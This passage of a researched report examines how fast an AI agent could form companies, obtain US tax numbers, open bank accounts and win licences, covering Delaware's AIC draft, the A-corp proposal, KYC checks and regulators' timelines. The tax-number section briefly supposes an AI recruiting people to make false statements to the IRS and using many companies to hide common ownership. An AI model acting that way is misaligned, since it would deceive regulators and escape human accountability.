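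#### The wait for a committee

Delaware can register an ordinary LLC within an hour, but an AIC would first need approval from at least six of a committee's ten voting members. These would include the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, or their deputies. The sandbox's administrator would have ten business days to check the application and consult other agencies. The committee would have to decide within 30 calendar days of the filing, but it could extend this once by up to 30 days, or longer if the applicant agreed.

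Applying quickly would save little time. Under the draft, a late decision would not count as approval, and applicants could not appeal a refusal. Each new use of an AI agent would need its own application, so someone who wanted fifty AICs for fifty different purposes would have to submit fifty applications to the same ten people.

The company could also be short-lived, because each test must finish within 24 months, the sandbox closes after 30 months, and the law expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. The June draft excludes banking, but Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that the exclusion covers all financial services and that AICs would not deal with the general public.

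#### The dispute over the shield

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will trade whether or not the law accommodates them. They say a recognised company would give courts and creditors an entity to pursue, whereas a ban would drive the activity offshore or onto anonymous networks.

Several law professors are unconvinced by the AIC. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called it "a solution in search of a problem", and Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia found no overall plan for dealing with harm such companies might cause, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that Andrew Baker of the University of California expects the liability shield to be too generous. Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the state wants to shield anyone and says it is trying to define where liability falls.

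The critics are right that a business using AI agents can already form an ordinary LLC, with people who answer for it. Fasken notes that managers avoid wrongdoing partly because they fear losing their jobs, reputations or freedom, and an AI agent has none of these to lose. The argument for a trial is that nobody yet knows how an AI-run company would behave, and a small, supervised test with business customers would produce evidence at limited risk.

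Both promoters also have a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. An AIC would pay $1,000 a year, compared with $300 for an ordinary LLC. Nay's firm leads the partnership with industry, and Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid it $10,000 for consulting in September.

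The proposal may not become law. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the chair of the US House of Representatives' oversight committee, demanded the state's documents on it because he feared it would protect powerful AI companies from the consequences of reckless actions. By the end of October the state's AI Commission still had questions and had not sent the draft to the governor or the legislature. Fasken wrote on 30 November that the proposal was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. Because it introduces a tax and fees, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber.

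### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a similar company for a different reason. They expect millions of AI agents that can copy themselves, split up a task and disappear, so that nobody can tell which one caused an accident. The law would then need to trace each action to a human, which they call thin identity. It would also need to tell AI agents apart, which they call thick identity, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

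Their answer to both is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. The owners would have to disclose who they are when they form the company, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record. A register would give each A-corp a unique identifier, ideally a string of letters and numbers, since people easily confuse names.

The A-corp would act through digital credentials. At the start, an AI manager would receive a private cryptographic key, and whoever holds the key could spend the company's money and sign its contracts. The manager could give other agents tokens with narrower powers and revoke those tokens later.

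In the paper's example, an AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. One copy may inspect the network settings but not change them. Another may look into paid services but must ask before spending anything, while a third may authorise purchases of up to $100. The A-corp's bank and suppliers check an agent's credential before accepting its instruction. An instruction has no legal effect without a valid credential, but with one it binds the A-corp, which cannot later claim that a subordinate agent exceeded its authority.

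The solution to thick identity depends on the prediction that, over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents that respond to fines and damages. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and in this scheme they would hold both through A-corps. The managers would therefore share control only with agents that have the same goals, and badly organised A-corps would go bankrupt. This reasoning borrows from the economics of ordinary firms, but nobody has tested it on AI agents, and a manager that cares only about the next few days might ignore a lawsuit that will take years.

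Tracing actions to a human looks more achievable because it uses authentication methods the software industry already has. It would work only if banks and suppliers turned away agents without credentials. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough, and that the law may eventually have to require an A-corp for any capable AI agent. They would let the owners keep limited liability, partly to encourage people to use the system, but would reconsider if this left too much harm uncompensated.

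Thousands of A-corps could trade without waiting for an official, because a computer can check a token almost instantly, whereas every AIC would need a committee's vote. But an A-corp would still need a human owner from the day it was formed. Disclosure would reveal the owner's name but not whether the owner understood what the company was doing.

### One tax number per person per day

An AI agent could prepare thousands of company registrations in parallel, but each would still need an accountable person, the identified human whom a registry, tax office or bank requires to stand behind an application. This requirement can limit speed even when the office answers at once, as with the American tax number.

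Most US businesses need an Employer Identification Number (EIN). In April 2011, after receiving a large number of applications, the IRS limited each responsible party to five EINs a day, according to TheTaxBook's *EIN Requests* (2011). Since 21 May 2012 the limit has been one a day, whether they apply online or by phone, fax or post. According to the IRS's *Topic 755*, the limit is meant to treat all taxpayers fairly. The Taxpayer Advocate Service still lists the limit, and the IRS manual for staff explains how to handle forms that exceed it.

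Companies could once use their own EINs to obtain more, without naming a human. The IRS has since ended this, according to CPA Practice Advisor. Applicants must now name a person on the form, however many companies stand between the new business and its ultimate owner.

If *h* people are willing to act as responsible parties, then *N* companies need at least

D = N/h

days to obtain their tax numbers, rounded up to a whole day. The previous section gave a price of $111,000 for registering a hundred Delaware LLCs with one-hour service. If one person stands behind all of them, the last tax number arrives on the hundredth day. With ten people it takes ten days. An AI that wanted a thousand companies with tax numbers by tomorrow would need a thousand people today, and neither faster drafting nor a higher fee would reduce that number. The British identity check causes no such wait, since one code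 serves for every company a person runs.

The responsible party must be a genuine owner, partner or principal officer of the business, and the IRS has said that it will keep taking action against misuse, the National Law Review reports. Someone who lends their name for a fee and has no say in the company does not qualify. An AI could still recruit people who accept real control, but they could then overrule it. It could also recruit people prepared to make a false statement to the IRS, but they would be taking a legal risk and might want more money for it.

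The shortage of people matters most to an AI that needs many companies. Separate companies keep one venture's debts away from the others and can hide that several businesses have the same owner. But a single company can sign any number of contracts, and, as in the A-corp example, many copies of an AI can work for it at once. An AI that uses one company needs only one willing person, although that person might be able to stop all of its business by dissolving the company.

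## Opening a bank account

A bank can refuse a lawful customer, and it keeps checking for as long as the account is open, whereas a company registry does most of its checking before it issues the certificate.

In Hong Kong, founders can incorporate a company within days, but opening a corporate bank account for it can take months and may fail, according to China Briefing's *Why Hong Kong Bank Account Applications Are Rejected (Part 1)*.

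### The checks in order

The international standards for KYC checks come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Nearly every country has written these standards into law, and some large banks have paid billions of dollars in fines for breaking the rules.

A bank first checks the company itself. According to *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), the FATF expects a bank to collect proof that the company exists, such as a certificate of incorporation, along with its articles and registered address. The bank also identifies the directors and anyone who will sign for payments, and checks that the company has authorised them.

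The bank then traces the owners. This takes little time if one person holds all the shares. If a shareholder is another company, the bank has to find out who owns that company too, and so on until it reaches people. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the applicant has an indirect stake of 30%, so under a 25% threshold like Britain's, the bank has to identify them. Under the FATF's rules it needs a verified copy of their government photo ID, usually a passport, or a visit in person. It also has to establish that this person really is the owner.

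The bank then asks what the account is for and where the money will come from. A hairdresser can answer in a sentence or two, but a start-up with an unusual product may have to supply profit forecasts, its sources of funding, the payments it expects and a business plan backed by correspondence with likely customers. Both examples come from *What it takes for start-ups to open bank accounts?*, a column by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks.

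Software compares the names of the company, its directors and its owners with sanctions lists, and usually also with lists of politicians and with news reports of wrongdoing. Many people share a name, so when the software finds a match, somebody has to work out whether the person on the list is the person on the form.

The bank combines all this into a risk rating. Under the FATF's risk-based approach, a customer with a higher rating should have to supply more evidence, and often a more senior person has to approve the account. Once the account is open, the bank monitors the payments and compares them with what the customer said to expect.

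### What sends a file to a human reviewer

OCBC's *Online Business Account opening* offers Hong Kong businesses an online form that takes as little as ten minutes to fill in. The business must be registered in Hong Kong and have no more than two directors or partners. The owner and other relevant people need a Hong Kong permanent identity card, and no shareholder may be a company. A firm with a foreign director or a corporate shareholder therefore can't use this quick route, whatever its business.

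An unfamiliar business model can also delay opening an account. HKMA noted that many complaints about refusals came from financial technology firms and other high-tech start-ups whose business models were new to the banks. In a number of cases, the bank opened the account after the firm explained its business. A company that AI agents run from day to day would be at least as unfamiliar to most banks today, and could expect similar questions.

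*How to Accelerate Account Opening* (2026), from the Association of Banks in Singapore, gives tips to private banks, whose wealthy clients have to document how they made their money. It attributes delays inside the bank to a shortage of skilled staff, manual work, repeated requests for information and doing steps one after another when they could overlap. The association recommends sorting accounts into simple and complex ones early, and sending the complex ones to panels of senior staff with the power to decide.

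Such panels may improve decisions and avoid some rounds of referral, but they meet on a schedule, and ABS warns that extensive reviews take time. Even with a complete file, an AI applicant could do nothing about the shortage of skilled staff.

### From one day to a hundred

Four firms that sell products or advice to banks have published figures on the wait. Kyckr's *The State of Customer Onboarding in Corporate Banking* draws on a survey of business owners. Encompass' *87% of corporate treasurers have abandoned banking applications due to lengthy onboarding* uses a poll of the people who manage companies' cash. nCino's *Transform Commercial Onboarding Into Your Competitive Advantage* takes its figure from a 2025 survey by Celent, a research firm. McKinsey's *Winning corporate clients with great onboarding* uses surveys and interviews with two dozen global banks. It is probably a few years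 old, because it contains forecasts up to 2025.

| Published by | Customers | Time to open an account |
|---|---|---|
| Kyckr | 400 UK business owners who had opened an account in the year to November 2020 | 88% within a week, including 15% within 24 hours |
| Encompass | Companies of 250 treasurers in the UK and US | 41 days on average |
| nCino, from Celent's survey | Commercial clients of banks worldwide | 49 days |
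| McKinsey | New corporate clients of global banks | Up to 100 days |

Most of the spread probably comes from differences between the customers. Nearly all the owners in Kyckr's sample were British and had a UK business, so they resembled the applicants OCBC's quick route is meant for. The sample also included only owners who had succeeded in opening an account. It left out anyone who was still waiting or whom every bank had refused, so the true share of applicants who get an account within a week must be lower than 88%.

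McKinsey's 100 days cover more than opening the account. Setting up a large client can also include testing the files it will use to send payments. Banks told McKinsey that KYC checks and account opening take more than 40% of the time, which would be a little over 40 days in a 100-day case. That is close to Encompass's average, though this may be a coincidence.

The firms behind these figures earn more if banks think their onboarding is slow, and some of the figures are easy to misread. Encompass reports that 87% of treasurers have abandoned an application, while nCino gives an abandonment rate of 7.7%. Encompass counts people who have ever abandoned one, and nCino presumably counts applications. If each application independently had a 7.7% chance of being abandoned, a treasurer would need to have made about 25 to have an 87% chance of having abandoned at least one. A treasurer at a multinational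 with accounts in many countries could conceivably have made that many, but the 87% figure is little guide to what a company applying for its first account should expect.

Kyckr's survey is more useful for understanding how the time is spent. Just over half the owners had to send the bank more information. Of these, 47% received one extra request, 34% received two and 19% received three or more. Across all accounts opened, that is an average of nearly one extra request each. Among owners who wanted the bank to change something, the most common wish was for it to request everything at the start.

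A well-prepared AI could avoid some of these rounds of questions and answer the rest within seconds. Other delays come from the bank. In Encompass's poll, 93% of treasurers said a bank had asked them for the same information more than once, which an applicant cannot prevent. About 39% of the owners in Kyckr's survey also had to visit a branch. Hardly any customers of purely digital banks did, and three-quarters of them had their account within three working days.

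### How the wait divides in Hong Kong

In June 2025 the Hong Kong government told the city's legislature that banks can generally open an account around two weeks after receiving the information they need, and that commercial organisations wait one to two months on average. China Briefing's *Why Hong Kong Bank Account Applications Are Rejected (Part 2)* reports both figures. They come closer than any of the surveys to separating the time the bank takes from the time the customer takes.

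If both describe the same customers, 16 to 46 days pass before the bank has a complete file, which is between half and three-quarters of the wait. An AI could shorten this part by preparing the file faster, but the applicant would still wait two weeks even if the AI assembled a perfect file instantly.

This split probably overstates the applicant's share of the time. The two weeks may describe easy cases, while the average includes hard ones. The bank also accounts for some of the time before the file is complete, because its staff need days to read each answer and decide what to ask next. Two weeks is therefore a reasonable guess at the minimum for an ordinary company in Hong Kong, and a complicated one should expect to wait longer.

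Refusals add months to the wait for a few companies but don't delay most. HKMA's *Bank account opening for small and medium-sized enterprises and start-ups* (2016) reports that several large retail banks surveyed in April 2016 rejected 10% of applications on average, and that one or two rejected far more. A company with an owner in a distant country or an odd business model may raise the same doubts at the next bank, so its attempts are not independent. If every attempt had an independent 90% chance of success, refusals would lengthen the average wait by only 11%.

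Banks also often decline to explain why they refused an applicant, though all retail banks in Hong Kong have a procedure for reviewing refusals, according to China Briefing. The lack of explanation could hinder an AI more than the wait, because it can correct a form in seconds only if it has the reason for the refusal.

The HKMA has tried to make opening an account easier. In 2016 it told banks that the risk-based approach does not require them to exclude every customer who might misbehave. Since 2019 it has encouraged banks to offer a basic account, with less paperwork, to companies that need only simple services, as HKTDC's *Simple accounts ease banking headaches* explains. Since April 2024 HSBC has been piloting forms that automatically take the company's name, address and directors from the official register (HSBC, 2024).

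### How often firms and banks ask for identification

All these times apply only if the bank carries out the checks. Several political scientists have tested whether banks and other firms do so. They wrote to the firms as customers and recorded which documents they were asked for.

Their first two experiments concerned firms that form companies for clients. In 2010–11 the researchers sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 such firms in more than 170 jurisdictions. The senders posed as consultants who wanted a company, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents they would need. The researchers randomly varied the supposed customer's nationality and the wording, so that some customers looked much riskier than others. They repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the outcomes.

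| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Firm asked for a certified copy of photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Firm asked for an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Firm asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of the firms that replied asked for no identification, and in the second about a quarter did. A decade of new rules had produced no visible improvement. But the two samples differ, because the researchers searched for firms more thoroughly the second time and some of the original firms had closed. Findley and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, and the difference of about one percentage point in the last row is too small to show that things got worse.

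In the first round, about 10% of emails to firms in the rich countries of the OECD led to an offer without any ID, compared with under 4% in offshore financial centres, which have the worse reputation. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, likewise found firms in OECD countries significantly less compliant than those in developing countries. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, found that reminding firms of the rules by mentioning international law had no significant effect.

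The third experiment tested banks. The researchers legally formed a dozen companies in places with different reputations for corruption, terrorism and tax evasion. (One of them, in Pakistan, was still awaiting registration after two years.) They sent 15,563 emails on behalf of these companies to about 5,000 banks, asking to open an account and which documents they would need. They also varied the company's stated turnover between $500,000 and $30 million.

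Banks answered 22.7% of the emails. In an earlier test, about three-quarters of the banks had ignored a harmless question from a potential customer, so most of the unanswered emails probably went to banks that never answer such emails. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's.

The 2021 draft describes banks as "remarkably insensitive to risk". They refused somewhat more often when the company had links to Pakistan or when the email demanded secrecy, but the other differences were small, and the company's turnover made no significant difference. In Delaware a founder can pay for a faster answer, but this evidence suggests that promising a bank more business does not get a better response.

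A press account, ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), presented the draft as proof that banks still turn a blind eye to risky customers. The researchers' later abstract, in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, is more cautious. It describes banks as moderately responsive to risk, with small effects, and suggests that staff follow a standard routine for every new company and rarely adjust it to the customer.

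The experiment measured replies to emails rather than decisions to open accounts, and a bank may ask for more once it has a formal application. The results may therefore make banks look laxer than they are. But other evidence also suggests that banks' checks can be lax. In 2011 the UK's financial regulator found that more than half of the banks it surveyed had failed to carry out the extra checks required for high-risk customers.

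The method also raises an ethical question, because the banks did not know they were taking part in research and spent staff time on the emails. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) argue in *Banking bad?* that the public benefits when researchers hold rich and powerful organisations to account. They also used real companies and true statements in the bank experiment.

These findings mean that an AI's need for a human to stand behind its company varies more in practice than in law. But most of the data predates the UK's compulsory identity checks for directors, and all of it predates accounts designed for AI agents.

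### Accounts that AI agents can operate

In 2026 several financial firms began offering accounts that an AI agent can use directly. In these products, the agent's access is separate from the customer's identity, much as it was for Manfred, the agent with its own LLC.

Meow, an American financial technology firm, lets an agent form a company, open a current account for it and issue a card in one chatbot conversation. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) writes for the firm that each agent can run its own company with its own account. By default the agent can't move money on its own. The human customer decides which kinds of transfer it may make, and sets a daily cap and a limit for each transaction. Arvanaghi doesn't explain who passes the identity check, but the company's tax number requires a named human, and the person who sets the limits is the most likely one to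 pass the bank's checks too.

Bank of Bots explicitly offers accounts and credit to AI agents, robots and drones, and announced what it called the first loan to an AI agent. The agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and was to manage the repayments. Its human operator had completed the KYC check, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. The money arrived as a digital currency in a wallet that the agent controlled. Such a wallet works without a bank account, but converting the currency into ordinary bank money normally requires an identity check. The report mentions no spending limit set by the operator, so the lender may protect itself mainly through the amount it lends and the credit score it calculates from the agent's past payments.

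Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company and the largest of the three firms, introduced Account for Agent in September 2026. It is a business account that an agent can use within set permissions. Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity in real time, and the business can step in, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). The customer is the business, so its owners presumably still have to pass the usual company checks. Ant promises to cover all losses if the agent acts on a malicious prompt or misreads an instruction.

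That promise gives Ant a reason to know which software is acting. Payment firms call this check "know your agent", and in September 2026 Ant, Visa and Mastercard began developing a common framework for it (TechNode, *Ant International, Visa and Mastercard develop Know-Your-Agent framework for AI payments*, 2026). If it succeeds, a payment firm could recognise an agent that another firm has already checked. The idea resembles the credentials that Arbel and colleagues want for A-corps. The software would be checked in addition to the people.

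These accounts save the AI a good deal of work once they are open, because it no longer has to ask a human to type in each payment, but they may not be much faster to open. Meow advertises an application that takes less than ten minutes, but that covers only the time the applicant spends on the form. Many technology firms like Meow depend on a partner bank, which can ask its own questions.

### AI on the bank's side

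Banks in Celent's survey still do six of the nine core KYC steps by hand, and 86% of them expect AI to speed up onboarding. McKinsey found that account opening was slow mainly because staff typed in client data and internal systems didn't share it. Software could plausibly solve both problems.

Incore Bank, in Switzerland, has completed a trial of AI agents for customer onboarding with Google Cloud and the technology services company Kyndryl. Several agents extracted customers' details from documents, checked them against other sources, gathered evidence and proposed a risk score with reasons, while people continued to oversee the process. The companies told The Paypers that the system extracted data with up to 99% accuracy and could cut onboarding from months to days.

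The claim about time is a projection from a proof of concept. The companies have not reported how many real customers used the system or how long any of them waited, and all three would benefit from a good result. The 99% accuracy could also leave errors in many files. According to McKinsey, a bank collects up to 150 data fields for a typical corporate client. If the accuracy applied to each field separately and errors were independent, only about 22% of 150-field files would be free of mistakes (0.99^150 ≈ 0.22), and the average file would contain one or two. Cross-checks could catch many of them, but someone would have to decide which of two conflicting entries is right.

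Automating only the applicant's side or only the bank's would leave much of the wait. Suppose that in a 45-day wait, which is in the middle of Hong Kong's range, 31 days are spent completing the file and 14 on the bank's review. An applicant who did their part instantly would cut the wait to 14 days at best. A bank that cut its review to two days, with customers as slow as before, would reduce the wait to 33. If both happened, the account could open in two days. The bank's AI could also question the customer's AI directly, which would shorten the exchange before the file is complete.

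Payment firms already aim for shorter waits than that. DoNews' *蚂蚁国际中小企业跨境交易年增50%，AI智能体为企业出海提速* (2026) reports that Ant expected 95% of merchants to be able to join its payment service Antom within an hour by the end of 2026. Antom lets shops accept payments but is not a bank account. The forecast also excludes the other 5% of merchants, which might well include an AI-run company with unusual owners.

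Hard cases will probably stay slow for longer. ABS recommends AI for screening names and writing up how clients made their money. It says AI could also help test whether a client's story is plausible, but notes that plausibility depends on the reviewer's judgement. A bank that faces a large fine for a bad decision has good reason to keep a person in charge of doubtful files, even if software could handle them in a minute.

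### Frozen and closed accounts

Even after the account opens, the customer has to keep the bank satisfied. Monitoring software compares payments with the business the customer described and raises an alert if they don't fit. A consultancy that expected ten invoices a month but receives thousands of tiny payments will probably get questions from the bank. AI agents could easily produce such patterns, since Ant's system lets them pay each other as little as a millionth of a dollar at a time.

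If the bank suspects a crime, it has to report the customer to the authorities, and many countries forbid it to tell the customer. It may also have to hold a payment. In the UK, under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal property normally asks the National Crime Agency for consent before making it. The agency has seven working days to answer. If it refuses, the bank must hold the payment for another 31 days, and a court can extend that period.

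Responding quickly hardly helps the customer during such a freeze. An AI agent could answer every question immediately, but the bank may not be allowed to ask the one whose answer it needs. Meanwhile, the company can't pay its staff or suppliers, and an AI that pays for its own computing power could lose access to it when the bills come due.

A bank can also close an account without suspecting any crime, for example because it no longer wants customers in a certain trade. It usually has to give notice, which gives the company time to look for another bank, but the new bank starts its checks from the beginning and may ask why the old one closed the account. Many businesses therefore keep accounts at two banks, although this means passing the checks twice.

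A change in the company can also lead the bank to repeat its checks. If the human owner or director it identified leaves, the bank has to identify the successor. An AI whose only human partner resigns could therefore lose access to its money while the company is still registered.

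## Obtaining a licence

In most countries a company with a bank account can sell furniture or software without a licence, but it needs one to hold other people's money, sell a new medicine or run a nuclear reactor. How long the licence takes depends largely on what the applicant must show the regulator.

The simplest licences require only a complete form. For others, the licensing authority must be satisfied that named people are honest and competent, that a firm is sound, or that a product is safe. Checking a form is generally fastest, followed by assessing people, firms and then products. An official can quickly see whether a form is complete, and can check a person's past in existing records. A new firm has no past, so the official has to judge its plan, and a product's safety can be shown only by tests.

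### Agents, managers and firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses most British financial firms, makes all these kinds of decision except the last. Its *Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26* gives how many calendar days the FCA took to decide each application after receiving it, for cases closed between January and March 2026.

| Decision | Legal deadline | A quarter took at most | Half took at most | Three-quarters took at most |
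|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an agent to a payment firm's entry | 2 months | 0 days | 0 days | 14 days |
| Approving a person for a controlled role | 3 months | 11 days | 19–23 days | 30–35 days |
| New firm, limited consumer credit | 6 months, or 12 if incomplete | 98 days | 124 days | 151 days |
| New firm, insurance | 6 or 12 months | 149 days | 170 days | 215 days |
| New firm, wholesale markets | 6 or 12 months | 126 days | 209 days | 270 days |
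| New firm, consumer investments | 6 or 12 months | 197 days | 241 days | 303 days |

An agent here is a business that provides payment services on a licensed firm's behalf, such as a corner shop that accepts money transfers. The FCA usually adds an agent to the register on the day the form arrives, presumably because the licensed firm has already vetted the agent and is responsible for what it does.

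The FCA takes about three weeks to approve a person, and must be satisfied that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. A new firm must propose at least one candidate with its own application, so a financial company run by AI agents would need an accountable person here too.

The median wait for a new firm is four to eight months, depending on the type of licence. It is shortest for limited consumer credit, which covers low-risk businesses such as shops that arrange loans for their customers. It is longest for firms that handle ordinary people's investments, where a bad decision could cost someone their pension.

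The fastest quarter of cases gives a rough idea of how much time a better application could save. If the best-prepared investment firms are in that quarter, a firm that moved from the median to the lower quartile would save 44 days out of 241. In a statement published with the figures, the FCA (2026) writes that complete and comprehensive applications are more likely to meet its targets. But firms that write good applications probably also have simpler plans and more experienced managers, so even 44 days may overstate what good drafting saves.

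A firm that already holds a licence waits much less to add an activity to it than a new firm waits for its first licence. In consumer investments, the median was 29 days for such a change and 241 days for a new firm. The FCA already knows the firm, its managers and its record, which is one reason to buy a licensed firm instead of founding one.

The FCA closed 1,172 applications from new firms in the year to March 2026, so a single AI that filed another thousand in a year would nearly double the FCA's workload for these applications.

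### When the clock starts and stops

The FCA must by law decide a payment firm's application within three months if it is complete and within 12 months if it is incomplete. In 2025/26 it missed the deadline for only two of the 31 payment firms that sought full authorisation. Yet the median wait for payment and electronic-money firms in early 2026 was around six months, most likely because most applications arrive incomplete and so fall under the 12-month deadline.

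A careful AI could save the most time in this field by making sure applications are complete, because the deadline for deciding a complete application is nine months earlier than for an incomplete one. But the FCA decides what counts as complete, and a business plan can have every heading filled in and still not make clear to an official how the firm will make money.

The British government wants shorter deadlines, and the FCA has begun working towards some of them voluntarily. It now aims to decide complete applications from new firms in general within four months and incomplete ones within ten. *Authorisations*, a summary by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, also lists ten months for incomplete applications from payment firms, with the limit for complete ones unchanged at three. In early 2026 the FCA missed its new targets for 12 of 44 payment and electronic-money firms. It said it had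 needed more time to reach a decision in some cases, a delay that a faster applicant could have done little to shorten.

A regulator's questions can also pause its deadline. The FCA may pause the period for approving a person while it waits for information. The EU's crypto-asset regulation, MiCA, limits such pauses. A national authority has 40 working days from receiving a complete application to license a crypto-asset firm or refuse it. It can pause this period for up to 20 working days while the firm answers its questions, but further questions don't pause it again. A decision should take eight weeks, or 12 if the firm uses the whole pause. An AI that answered within the hour would save most of those extra four weeks. For ordinary payment firms, EU law allows three months from a complete application.

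Applicants rarely benefit when a regulator misses its deadline. The FCA publishes the share of its decisions that are late, but the firm still has to wait. A model law on money transmission, which many American states have adopted in whole or in part, gives an official 120 days to decide a complete application, after which it counts as approved. The official can extend the period for good cause, so the rule mainly prevents applications from being forgotten.

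Official averages can also understate how long a firm waits. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, stops counting when a firm withdraws its application and treats a later application as a separate case, according to notes that RegAlert reproduces. A firm that withdraws after five months and succeeds six months after reapplying is counted as two cases of ordinary length, although it waited at least 11 months.

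### Moving money in America

An American firm that transfers money for customers needs several permissions, which differ in what the firm must convince the authorities of. It must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. Registering is little more than filling in forms, and the bureau warns the public that registration is not an endorsement.

The firm also needs a money-transmitter licence from nearly every state where it has customers. State officials examine its finances and usually want fingerprints from the people who control it. The states' rules are similar but not identical, so an applicant has to adapt the same material dozens of times.

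An AI could shorten the wait when a firm has to apply for a licence in every state. If a small legal team finishes one application a week, it files the fiftieth almost a year after the first. An AI could file all fifty on the same day, as long as the owners had given their fingerprints and the firm had the required capital. The firm would then be licensed nationwide once the slowest state had approved its application. Few other licences could be sped up this much by faster drafting alone.

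A national bank charter lets a company avoid most of the state licences, but the company must convince the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which grants the charter, that the whole bank is sound. OCC's *Key Data & Statistics* counts nine charter applications in the 2025 fiscal year, with one conditional approval and no refusals. The rest were presumably withdrawn or still pending at the end of the year.

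The absence of refusals is misleading if the OCC encourages firms to withdraw instead, as Klaros, a consultancy that advises applicants, says it does. The Dutch online bank bunq withdrew its application in January 2024 after 301 days. An older edition of the OCC's *Key Data & Statistics* gives a target of 45 or 60 days for a charter decision, which the agency met in five of the seven cases it decided in 2018 and 2019. That target is of little use to applicants if hard cases never reach a decision.

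Good drafting does matter at the start. The OCC (2026) warns that it will return a materially deficient filing, such as one missing a director's biographical or financial details, before doing any meaningful work on it. An AI could easily check for such gaps. According to Bank Director, a trade magazine, other applications look good at first but prove weak once an experienced official examines the details of the business model. An AI might also find those weaknesses before the application is filed, but rewriting the text would not fix all of them.

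Rewriting an application cannot fix a poor compliance record. SEON's *The OCC Only Explains Itself When It Says No*, a blog post by a company that sells fraud-prevention software, describes the OCC's refusal of a money transmitter's application for a trust bank. The OCC refused because the firm had a history of breaking anti-money-laundering rules and its managers lacked experience with trust business. Nineteen days earlier, it had conditionally approved the same type of charter for Connectia Trust, whose parent company is supervised by Japan's financial regulator. The refused firm could hire new managers within months, but it would need years of compliance to improve its record. A newly formed company run by AI agents would have no compliance record.

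### New medicines

A company has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its drug is safe and that it works. The FDA's agreement with the industry, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, sets out the timetable for the agency's reviews, which companies help to fund through fees.

The company should meet the FDA at least two months before applying to agree on what a complete application will contain. After receiving the application, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months of the end of that 60-day period, and 90% of priority applications within six. A standard review therefore takes about 12 months from submission to decision, and a priority review about eight.

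A careless applicant can lengthen the process. The FDA can refuse to accept an incomplete application. It can also extend the deadline by three months if the company submits a major new analysis during the review, or if the FDA has to inspect a factory that the company left off its list. Software should be able to prevent an omission like that.

The FDA generally keeps to the timetable. Its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* gives preliminary figures showing that it met the deadline for 100% of applications for new active ingredients, in both types of review. The deadlines are performance goals, so a drug does not automatically become legal to sell if the FDA misses one.

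Of the applications filed in the 2024 fiscal year, the FDA approved 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones in the first round. A company that resubmits with substantial new material can expect another six months of review. If every standard application that failed were resubmitted once, the extra round would add about two months to the average review time (0.32 × 6 ≈ 1.9), not counting the time companies needed to respond. Flawless applications could save roughly those two months only if better writing could have prevented every failure, which it could not where the FDA wants another trial.

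#### Priority at the regulator's choice

Companies can sometimes pay for a faster review. Under older schemes, for example, the FDA gives a voucher for priority review to a company that develops a drug for certain neglected diseases. The company may sell the voucher, and buyers have often paid $100 million or more for one. Priority review saves about four months.

In June 2025 the FDA announced a different voucher, for drugs that serve national priorities such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* sets a target of one to two months for a decision and does not allow companies to sell the voucher. The legal standards for approval stay the same. The FDA saves time by communicating with the company earlier, reviewing documents as they arrive, and having reviewers and senior officials discuss the application together.

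FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026) announced the approval of Foundayo, a weight-loss pill, 50 days after filing. The approval came on 1 April, 294 days before the original goal date of 20 January 2027. The 50 days seem to leave out the time between submission and filing. Under a standard 12-month timetable, the goal date implies a submission around 20 January 2026, ten weeks before the approval.

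Voucher holders also submit part of the application early. FDA's *The Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* asks for manufacturing data and the proposed label at least 60 days before the final part, so the FDA may have had some of the file for months when the official count begins. Two weeks before Foundayo's approval, Eglovitch (2026) mentioned doubts in *This Week at FDA* about the commissioner's claims of speed. Even if the true time is closer to four months than two, it is still much shorter than a year.

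In August 2026 the FDA approved Rasonque, a drug for pancreatic cancer, about a month after the company completed its submission (Wu, 2026, *Revolution drug heralded as a pancreatic cancer breakthrough cleared by FDA*). The approval came six and a half months before the deadline.

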